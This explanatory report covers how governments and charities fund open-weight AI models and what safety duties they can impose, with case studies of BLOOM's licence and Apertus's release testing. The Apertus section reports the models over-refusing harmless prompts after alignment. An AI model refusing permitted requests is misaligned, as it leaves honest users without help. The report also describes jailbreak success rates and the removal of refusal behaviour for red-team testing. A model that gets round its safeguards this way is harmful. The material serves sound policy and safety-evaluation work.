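# Public and philanthropic funding for open-source AI and its safety obligations

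## What public and charitable money for open AI is, and how it can carry safety conditions

Governments and charities pay for some of the AI models, datasets and software tools that anyone may download and use. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Companies build the best-known ones. Others come from universities, national laboratories and nonprofit groups, which rarely have the means for such work and depend on a public endowment: money, computing time or staff that a government or charity gives to build AI for public use. (The word "endowment" often means invested capital; the sense here is wider.)

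AI of this kind is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it. Whoever pays for such a model therefore has to decide, or leave someone else to decide, what the recipient must do about misuse risk, which is the likelihood and severity of deliberate harm by people using a released model or tool.

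### What the money buys

Computing time is what outsiders most often lack, and public supercomputers have supplied a good deal of it. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. BigScience, a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, trained its model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public machine in France. The German nonprofit LAION used public machines in Germany and Italy, and the American group EleutherAI used one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

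Money also pays for salaries, since a training run across thousands of chips needs engineers who can use a supercomputer efficiently. It pays for datasets, because somebody has to collect the text, clean it and sort out the copyright, and for tools such as software for testing models. A finished model is expensive to run for large numbers of users, so Tan and colleagues want public funding to cover hosting, further training and upkeep as well as the initial training. They are advocates (the lead author is affiliated with the Public AI Network and with Current AI, a pooled fund), but they acknowledge a weakness on their own side. They write that safety work needs steady money, and that volunteer communities and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide it.

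### The instruments

A funder can hand over these things in several legal forms, and the form affects how much say the funder keeps.

- A grant pays for work that the recipient has proposed. The recipient runs the research, and the funder attaches grant conditions: duties the recipient accepts in return for funding, which the funder can enforce. The usual means are to hold back an instalment, reclaim money or turn down the next application.
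- A computing allocation gives hours on a supercomputer and no cash. The operator's terms of use apply, and the operator can stop a job that breaks them. Once the recipient has used the last hour and copied the model elsewhere, that hold is gone.
- A contract buys a defined product. The buyer can write a safety test into the specification and refuse to pay for a model that fails it, which makes a contract the easiest place to put a precise requirement.
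- A pooled fund collects money from several governments, foundations or companies and passes it on through its own staff. The recipient signs with the fund, so a contributor that wants a condition has to get it through the fund's board or into its own agreement with the fund.
- A treaty body is an organisation that states create by international agreement, as European states did with the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Its founding document binds the members and is slow to change, for better or worse.

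Projects often mix these forms. A university team may pay salaries from a research grant and get machine time from a separate allocation, each with terms written by a different office. Quite possibly, neither set of terms mentions publishing the model.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. For practical purposes, those numbers are the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes many steps between purely internal use and complete publication, but puts the critical boundary where the weights become public.

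A fully open model is an open-weight model released with its training data, code and recipe. Few developers release one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. One fully open model is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained on public supercomputers. Full openness matters for safety because outsiders who have only the weights can test how a model behaves but cannot check the data and methods used to train it. It also requires more release decisions, which are choices to publish, delay, restrict or withhold a model, dataset or tool, because somebody has to decide about the data as well as the weights.

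### Why publication is hard to reverse

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once other people have copied it, taking down the original changes very little.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from one site. Taking a model off the main download sites makes it harder to find, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

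Releasing a model's weights also makes it harder for the developer to enforce its acceptable-use policy, the list of uses it forbids. A company with a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can set the same rules as legal terms, but it usually has no way of knowing who is breaking them.

People who have a model's weights can switch off any filter that came with it and train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so building safeguards into the weights can at best make them laborious to remove.

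Openness can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists its benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or retire. Some safety research is also impossible without the weights.

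### Five moments at which a funder can impose a duty

Since so little control survives publication, the timing of a duty matters a great deal. Take an invented grant. A science ministry backs a university consortium to train an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

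6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours for this, so 4,000 chips would need about six and a half weeks. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the final run would cost just under $9 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about ten times the ministry's figure.

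The ministry's first step is to choose a project. Plans are very easy to change at this stage because nothing has been built. The ministry can ask whether the model needs strong abilities in a field such as virology, and can prefer a proposal that does without them. It can also ask applicants which potential attackers they are worried about. Zhang proposes that developers describe these attackers before testing, under six headings: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that adds nothing for a state laboratory might add a lot for a capable amateur, so a test designed around one is a poor guide to the risk from the other.

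A grant agreement can turn good intentions into obligations. The invented ministry might use it to require a pre-release evaluation by someone outside the consortium, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its weights are published. The ministry might also set aside a budget for the evaluation, name the person or board that decides on release, and withhold the last fifth of the money until the results arrive. The consortium may still do things the agreement leaves out, but it does them voluntarily and can stop.

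During training, the main option is data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. The agreement has to be in place before the run starts, because filtering afterwards is useless and a faulty filter may not be discovered until the run ends. Casper and colleagues report that several research teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards by filtering, but that a filter OpenAI researchers tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering does less against general traits such as toxicity, and nobody yet knows how well it could separate attack from defence in computer security. One multi-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, which for the invented grant would be under 44,000 chip-hours, or less than $90,000. That filter also removed many harmless documents, a loss that a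 consortium of scientists would notice.

Release is the last point at which anyone can withhold the model. Before then, the consortium can test the model as built, as well as versions that testers have deliberately tampered with. The tampered versions are more relevant for open weights, since some users will tamper with the model too. The consortium can also offer the model through a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights. Test results are hard to interpret, however. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A duty to test is therefore incomplete unless the agreement also specifies which results would delay or block publication, and who decides when the results are unclear.

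After release, the consortium's remaining duties are modest. It can collect reports of misuse, track modified copies where they appear in public, correct its documentation, and withdraw any service it hosts itself. This work takes staff, and the grant may have ended by then. The ministry's strongest leverage at this stage is probably the consortium's application for funding for its next model.

### The argument over special duties

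Supporters of special duties argue that taxpayers and donors pay for a publicly funded model without choosing it, so they can fairly ask the institutions that spend their money to answer for foreseeable harm. They add that a damaging release would reduce public trust in the university or ministry behind it and in later programmes. They also argue that a funder can secure safety commitments by agreement before work begins, while a government could require the same of a private developer only by legislation.

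Opponents reply that publicly funded models usually trail the frontier (the most capable models of the day). They argue that these models therefore pose little marginal risk, which is the misuse risk a release adds to what existing models, tools and publications already allow, though this is disputed. They also argue that conditions slow science, because reviews delay publication and take up small teams' time, and filters remove useful material along with the hazardous. A researcher who finds the terms too heavy can build on a company's open-weight model instead, which leaves the funder with no say.

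### How far open models trail closed ones

The opponents' first point depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Several groups measured this in 2026, and on general ability the best open-weight models are about three to four months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on a common index and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026; its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about three months for October 2025. On these figures,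 the general gap has not been closing lately. Zhang, like Casper and colleagues, repeats estimates of six to twelve months, but these look out of date for general ability. All these comparisons use released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

AISI's July estimate is that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the network result less, since it rests on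 fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate doesn't cover biology or any other field. A separate assessment by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of a closed model from February.

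AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the large jump made in April by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also from July, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still fell short, reaching step 17 of the same network attack on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next open model had strong abilities of the kind that had set Mythos Preview apart, with weak safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, placed the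 same model six to seven months behind the closed frontier, at the upper end of AISI's range.

The open models that lead these rankings all come from companies. Publicly funded ones tend to rank lower. One reason in Europe, according to Tan and colleagues, is that national projects split the available computing time among so many models that none had enough to reach the frontier. Even so, a three-year grant spans several of these gaps. If the invented ministry's agreement required the consortium to test only abilities beyond those of today's best open model, the clause would refer to a model that others had long overtaken by the time the weights were ready.

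## BLOOM: an ethical charter and a licence with use restrictions

BLOOM began with conversations in early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI is the French public agency that owns the supercomputer Jean Zay, and IDRIS is the computing centre that runs it. According to BigScience's *Short history*, the group applied for 5 million hours of computing time that February and then opened the project to researchers abroad. More than 1,200 people eventually registered. The model they released in July 2022 has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

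### The computing grant

In a statement quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2022), BigScience estimated that the grant was worth €3 million and named GENCI and the national research centre CNRS as the donors. BLOOM's model card, the information sheet published with the model, gives a compatible figure of $2–5 million for equivalent cloud computing, including early experiments. Both figures are the recipient's own estimates. GENCI's announcement, *Bloom* (2022), gives the computing hours but no price.

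*BLOOM*, the project's main technical paper (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), reports 1,082,990 chip-hours for the final run, which is what 384 chips use in about 117 days. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* gives 5 million hours, the amount in the application. That larger figure probably includes earlier experiments.

Le Scao and colleagues cite the grant by its allocation number (2021-A0101012475) but don't give its conditions, and neither do BigScience's history or the CNRS and GENCI announcements. These four documents therefore don't show whether GENCI asked for a misuse review, a safety test or a say in the release decision. Both public bodies mentioned the licence approvingly once it existed. GENCI wrote that it limits potentially dangerous uses, and CNRS that it prohibits malicious ones, but neither wrote that it had required such a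 licence.

### A charter for the participants

The safety rules on record are ones the participants made for themselves. BigScience's ethical charter applies to the project's members and the documents they write, and isn't an instruction to the model. Participants contributed their views, and specialists in applied ethics and law did the final revision. The aim was consensus, and members had a right to object to any value they disagreed with. Because the contributors held different moral outlooks, the drafters borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, which assumes such differences.

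The charter separates values that matter in themselves (inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility) from values that serve them. Working in many languages serves diversity, and the community could replace it with something that promoted diversity better.

The charter devotes little space to misuse. The members commit to publishing their results openly while considering the risks of using the model. They acknowledge that they can't predict every use, and refer the reader to the licence and the model card. Contributors are accountable individually and collectively, but the charter sets no penalty, names no one to judge compliance and specifies no test result that would stop a release. Le Scao and colleagues describe BigScience as a collaboration whose goal was to release a language model publicly. The charter could influence how the model was released, and it did contribute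 to the licence.

### How the licence works

A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lets people use a model on condition that they avoid certain uses and impose the same limits on anyone they pass it to. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, had argued that licensing could make such conditions legally enforceable. BigScience first considered a simpler condition, a ban on commercial use. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, the participants dropped the idea because they found that "commercial" was hard to define and that whether a use was commercial was often less relevant to the risk of harm than its other features.

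The licence they wrote instead is dated 19 May 2022, and ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) reproduces the full text. It lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute BLOOM free of charge, including for profit, but an attachment lists thirteen forbidden uses.

Six of the restrictions concern abuse: breaking any applicable law, exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods to harm people, using personal information to harm someone, harassment, and impersonation. Three more cover discrimination and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Another three bar high-stakes uses, including "medical advice and medical results interpretation", fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and predictions for police, courts or asylum officials. The last forbids publishing BLOOM's text "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated". Jernite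 and colleagues write that the drafters drew on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. No restriction specifically covers weapons, computer attacks or dangerous biology, so a licensor would have to rely on the general ban on breaking the law.

The restrictions are meant to continue to apply when the model is passed on. A company that turns BLOOM into a chatbot and sells it may write its own commercial terms, but paragraph 4 requires it to include the thirteen restrictions as an enforceable provision, notify its customers of them and give them a copy of the licence. A customer who resells the chatbot has the same duties. The licence defines its terms broadly, so offering the model through a website counts as distribution, and a new model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it counts as a derivative.

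After a breach, paragraph 7 lets the licensor restrict use "remotely or otherwise", update the model electronically and alter its output. That may work for a hosted service, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. No clause ends a user's permission after a forbidden use, and the only termination clause covers people who sue over patents. The copyright permission is "irrevocable" but also subject to the licence's conditions, so a licensor could argue that a user in breach no longer has permission, and a court would have to decide. The licence doesn't set fixed damages or specify a court or governing law.

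### Tests and warnings before release

While some participants worked on the licence, others prepared tests. Jernite and colleagues describe three kinds planned for during and after the last phase of training: tests of the model's internal workings, of its performance on practical tasks, and of bias and social impact. They warn that the bias tests could reveal serious problems but could not show there were none. Training ended on 6 July 2022 and BigScience announced the release on 12 July, which left less than a week for work on the finished model.

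The results that Le Scao and colleagues later published are mostly about ability in translation, summarisation, grammar and programming. BLOOM solved 15.5 per cent of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt, against 28.8 per cent for OpenAI's Codex, a much smaller model specialised for code. To test for bias, the team gave BLOOM pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and found almost no overall preference. The test covered English and French, two of BLOOM's 46 languages, and its designers had doubts about how well it applied to this kind of model. The paper's toxicity result came from HELM, an outside benchmark, on which BLOOM was slightly more toxic than average in English.

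Neither the paper nor Jernite and colleagues' account of the plan includes a test of whether BLOOM could help someone write malware, run a disinformation campaign or make a weapon. Such tests were less common in 2022 than they are now. BLOOM was a modest model even then, with English accuracy roughly level with an early version of GPT-3 on the HELM benchmark, so its marginal risk for English-speaking users was probably small. The risk may have been larger in languages that few other models handled well, but HELM's English tests don't measure that.

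The model card, BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022), describes misuses including spam, disinformation and influence operations, defamation, harassment, deception, impersonation and surveillance without consent. It also warns that the model may contain stereotypes and overrepresent some viewpoints. The card puts high-stakes settings out of scope, with examples including biomedicine, law, politics, finance and scoring people for jobs or credit.

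### Who would notice a breach, and who would sue

As with other open-weight models, the developer would not see most breaches, and a harassing message doesn't show which model produced it. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Existing scanners may find a RAIL-licensed component in software, but they are much worse at showing what people do with it. This is a concession from supporters, since McDuff and co-author Contractor were among those who proposed these licences in 2020.

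The duty to pass on the restrictions is easier to check, because licence labels are public. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Where the model had a machine-learning licence, a category that includes RAIL and Meta's Llama licence, only 4.2 per cent of the links to an application kept that kind of label. BigCode, a later collaboration, adapted BLOOM's licence for its code-writing model, StarCoder. Of the 321 StarCoder applications in the study with a known licence, 314 had dropped the restrictions from their label.

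The researchers compared licence labels without reading the full legal terms, and they could only follow models whose developers declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face. A missing label may not always be a breach, since an application that fetches StarCoder from its original page isn't obviously redistributing it, but its users still don't learn that any restrictions exist. An earlier and broader audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5 per cent of all steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence.

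Even when the person who broke the licence is known, it is unclear who would sue. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a large and loose group whose workshop was winding down by the time of the release. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell raised this problem with the general-purpose version of the licence in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023). He imagined BigScience releasing a model, a company improving it, and a stranger using the company's version to harass him. He thought the licence left open whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, and whether BigScience could sue the company if it did nothing.

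The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, treats a lawsuit as a last resort. Its *FAQ* advises contacting the user first and, if that fails, asking the hosting site to take the offending model down. A takedown is the most realistic remedy for BLOOM, since Hugging Face coordinated the project and runs the main hosting site. It works against people who publish a modified BLOOM without the restrictions, but not against those who use the model privately.

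Neither the *FAQ* nor the 2025 and 2026 studies report a case in which anyone enforced BLOOM's licence. They could have missed a private letter or a quiet takedown, but those would not give would-be violators a public example to worry about. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to the general-purpose version, leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when unenforced, because someone could always enforce them, but concedes that restrictions on paper might not be enough. The threat of enforcement probably does deter a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it seems unlikely to deter an anonymous harasser who already ignores the law.

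### The conflict with open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does not allow a licence to restrict fields of use, so hospitals, armies and casinos can all use open-source software on the same terms. BLOOM's licence does restrict use, and the RAIL Initiative acknowledges in its *FAQ* that such licences are not open source. A developer who modifies BLOOM can't publish the result under an ordinary open-source licence, because the thirteen restrictions must also apply to the modified version.

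Restrictions can also apply to harmless work. When Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face invited comments on a page called *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one researcher objected to the rule on labelling machine-written text. He worked on linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking prose, and the rule would affect that entire field. The RAIL Initiative says users in such cases can ask the licensor for an exception, which puts the burden on people honest enough to ask.

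The licence's defenders reply that "open" need not mean "open source". People can still download, study, change and sell the model, and the restrictions affect only particular uses. They say the duty to pass the restrictions on resembles copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that modified versions must stay under the same terms. They also argue that open-source licences were written for code and fit trained models badly.

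Some outsiders sympathise with this view. McDuff and colleagues quote PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, as preferring very open models with a licence "which does not allow unethical usage". In a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one contributor argued that BLOOM's licence mainly affects the freedom to use the model for any purpose. If a developer also publishes its code and methods, anyone with enough computing power can train an unrestricted equivalent. This is a good defence of BLOOM's openness, but it also makes the licence a weaker safety measure, at least against a well-funded attacker.

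### What later projects chose

Other developers quickly adopted the licence and edited it. The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion omitted the labelling rule that had troubled the steganographer. Another removed the duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model, which some users had read as a requirement to keep paying for upgrades.

A minority of models still had RAIL-type licences in 2025. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1 per cent had use restrictions and 61.5 per cent had an open-source licence. The restricted group includes company terms such as those for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so licences descended from BLOOM's make up a smaller share. An earlier study, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), found that RAIL licences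 were the second most common type and that their share passed 20 per cent within eighteen months of mid-2022. If the two counts are comparable, use restrictions have become less common relative to open-source licences, even though more models carry them. The 2026 figures from Jewitt and colleagues confirm that developers still build on models with such licences, but do not show how many new models adopt them.

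Two later projects with public money were licensed differently from BLOOM. The Swiss model Apertus has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, and a separate acceptable-use policy. The American nonprofit laboratory Ai2 tried its own use-restricted licences but later moved away from them.

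## Apertus: how Swiss public institutions decide whether to release a model

Three Swiss public institutions build Apertus (Latin for "open"), a family of fully open language models. They are ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal institutes of technology, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, a unit of ETH Zurich. In September 2025 they released the first version in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody had trained a fully open model on this scale before. The 70-billion-parameter model matches the invented ministry's model in size and amount of training data, so training it also took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

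CSCS (2026) announced the release of Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The team had trained the existing small model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion more, and had taught both to accept images and sound. The extra training brings the large model's total to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report published in October, explains how the team tests a model before releasing it, in far more detail than BigScience gave for BLOOM.

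### A computing grant between partners

Xu and colleagues acknowledge a grant from CSCS and say the project's total allocation was 9 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would be worth $18 million. The main training runs for the two models used about 2 million of those hours. The rest had to cover later training stages, experiments, testing and time when reserved chips sat idle.

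CSCS both funds the project and works on it. Its engineers tuned the training runs, two of its staff are among the project's advisers, and it now offers Apertus 1.5 to Swiss academics through a hosted service. A funder in this position hears about problems early and can stop a job on its own machine, but it also has an interest in the model being released.

CSCS's security rules did interrupt the work once. To collect training images, the team's software contacted huge numbers of web addresses, a few of them on security blacklists. This set off CSCS's monitoring, and internet providers eventually blocked an address that other scientists on the machine also used. The team paused the downloads until it had built a better filter with CSCS's security staff. The concern was network security, not how people might use the finished model.

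The acknowledgement, the technical report's chapter on release and governance, and CSCS's July announcement don't mention any grant conditions about misuse, though the allocation agreement may contain some. Based on these three texts, the institutions appear to follow their release procedure voluntarily.

### Safety training and the charter

The procedure starts during training, when the team tries to make the model behave safely with ordinary users. Apertus 1.5 learned how to answer questions by training on 3.7 million example conversations, of which only about 16,000 were safety examples of it refusing. Most of its safety behaviour comes from the later alignment stages, which adjust how a model responds. First, another AI model scores several answers to the same prompt, and Apertus learns to prefer the best to the worst. Then it learns to follow a charter.

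The Apertus charter sets out principles for the model's answers, whereas BigScience's charter was for its members. The Apertus charter does not govern ETH Zurich, EPFL or CSCS, and the way the team uses it would not oblige anyone to run a safety test or delay a release.

In the charter stage, Apertus answers a prompt, and a judge model reads the answer and the charter and suggests improvements. Training then shifts Apertus towards the answer it would have given if it had seen those suggestions. The team used 8,354 prompts on sensitive subjects, and the run took two hours on 128 chips. The judge was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. That brought it closer to the charter but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3 per cent, so they kept the outside judge.

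Only the 8-billion-parameter model went through this stage before release. In early trials the stage damaged the 70-billion-parameter model's mathematics, so the team left it out. After the release, they found that the cause was a mismatch in how two training runs had converted text into tokens. The omission probably made little difference, since repeating the stage correctly raised the larger model's charter score by only 2.4 per cent. Even without the stage, the released larger model scored 72.2, against 66.7 for the smaller one. The episode still shows how much discretion the institutions have, since they could drop a charter stage to protect performance and still publish.

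The team publishes the charter, the training recipe and the judge's instructions. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model. This is useful to a researcher or public office with different values, and equally to someone who wants to remove all the model's ethical constraints.

### What the standard benchmarks found

The team then runs each release candidate through published tests. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and its score is the share of attempts in which the model complies. The team used both direct requests and requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts people have written to get around a model's refusals. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Each has four options, so guessing would score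 about 25 per cent.

Xu and colleagues give these results, in per cent:

| Test | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success (lower is better) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| WMDP, accuracy (no preferred direction) | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 |
| Toxic text in several languages (lower is better) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

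On HarmBench, 26.5 per cent of attempts to get harmful output from the small model succeeded. The model refused nearly all direct requests, with only 1.3 per cent succeeding, but known jailbreaks worked 31.5 per cent of the time. The overall figure implies that jailbreaks made up about five-sixths of the test. Other open models vary widely on the same test. Only 1.6 per cent of attempts succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, compared with 39.2 per cent against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so Apertus could be much harder to jailbreak than it is.

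WMDP measures a model's knowledge, regardless of whether the model would share it with a malicious user. Both models score well above chance and slightly above their predecessors. The team doesn't try to lower the score, since it overlaps with general ability, and a model that has learned a lot of biology will answer more of the biology questions correctly. The overlap may be incomplete, because Qwen3.5 9B scored 45.8, well below the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, but did better on long documents and on using software tools. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A high score is also weak evidence of danger, since picking the right option is far easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure.

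Both models improved on two tests of bias and hateful language but got worse on toxic text in several languages, as the table shows. Xu and colleagues call the toxicity low throughout, and it is about the same as in OLMo 3, the fully open model they use for comparison. The result is still awkward for a model whose main selling point is its range of languages. The new ability to read images also brought a weakness. Harmful requests that used images succeeded 38.0 per cent of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model, and three of the four similar models in the comparison did better.

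OR-Bench tests for the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as a parent's question about which household chemicals are poisonous. On its hard subset, the small model refused 3.6 per cent of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 81.5 per cent at release. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues warn that some prompts in the subset do deserve a refusal, so the figures show a trend rather than the share of harmless requests that Apertus refuses. Manual testing also found the models too cautious. Most of the increase in refusals came while the judge model was scoring answers, even though it scored the small model's answers only for helpfulness.

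This caution mostly burdens honest users. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses may have to rephrase the question or use another model, while a determined attacker can try a jailbreak or remove the model's refusal behavior.

### A manual evaluation that can block release

Xu and colleagues argue that a high average is good enough in a performance test, such as one for mathematics, but not in a safety test, because a single risk that is both likely and severe can be enough to block a release. The team therefore examines every release candidate by hand, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, in Cyrillic script, because it has less training data and many people in Switzerland speak it.

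For malicious uses, the testers also examine versions of the model with the refusal behaviour removed. A refusal from the ordinary version does not show whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or has it but is withholding it. With open weights, only a lack of knowledge is reassuring, because users can remove the refusal behaviour themselves. The team also gave outside evaluators access to the altered versions.

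Three outside organisations had early access to the model. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, evaluated it on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, assessed the model's overall risk and helped evaluate its offensive cyber abilities, which Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, also examined. None of the three developed Apertus, so none was evaluating its own work. However, the first two belong to the federal defence department, and the federal government also funds ETH Zurich and EPFL.

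The internal testers' most serious finding was that, with refusals removed, the models produced realistic-looking instructions for making weapons. In the cases examined, none of the instructions was sufficient for someone to build a weapon at home, and none added to what is already on the web. The testers found nothing useful in the models' answers about military and insurgent methods.

Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use for attacking computers and much less capable at it than other common open-weight models. The models also did not follow structured formats reliably enough for an attacker to automate the work. The safety team decided that these findings were no reason to block the release.

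The team used a test based on Swiss Supreme Court cases to assess whether the model would help with sexual abuse, including abuse of children. Apertus 1.5 refused much more often than version 1.0 and about as often as other open-weight models of its size. With refusals removed, it was no more compliant than altered models that anyone can already download.

For influence operations, the testers tried but failed to produce fake biographies, social media posts and short articles, in several languages with less training data, that common free detectors would miss. This is a slightly strange standard, because few people run a post through a detector before believing it, so a persuasive text that a detector would flag could still mislead them. In other tests, the models rarely repeated known disinformation and did not follow instructions hidden in images.

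The models did worse in Serbian, the low-resource language tested. In every other language tested, they consistently corrected harmful health advice and nearly always rejected a made-up lawsuit against a real person. In Serbian they did both less reliably, and they also refused weapons requests less often. The team still released them, reasoning that their health and defamation results were better than those of other open-weight models. Apertus has training data in more than a thousand languages, so testing one low-resource language leaves its safety in other low-resource languages largely unknown.

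### What the tests left out

The weapons test assumes a moderately skilled attacker who works at home and gets the necessary knowledge by prompting the model. The team excludes biological weapons because producing and maintaining them requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because their components are hard to obtain and assemble. Xu and colleagues accept that such tests are important for frontier models, but don't consider them a primary concern for a medium-sized open model.

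This is a reasonable way to set priorities with limited staff, and it follows Zhang's request that developers name an attacker. But the choice of attacker largely determines the result. A graduate student with access to a university laboratory already has the equipment that the home attacker lacks, and the tests provide little evidence of how much Apertus might help such a student. Spiez Laboratory may have considered this case, since its remit included biological weapons, but Xu and colleagues describe neither its methods nor its separate findings.

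Other gaps have more ordinary causes. The team planned to test how people relate to the model but did not finish in time for the release. It ran manual tests on suicide and self-harm but withheld the results because it wasn't sure the tests measured what they were meant to. It did not test financial, legal or electoral advice specifically. To its credit, the team lists these shortcomings in an appendix table, along with the hazards it evaluated only in part.

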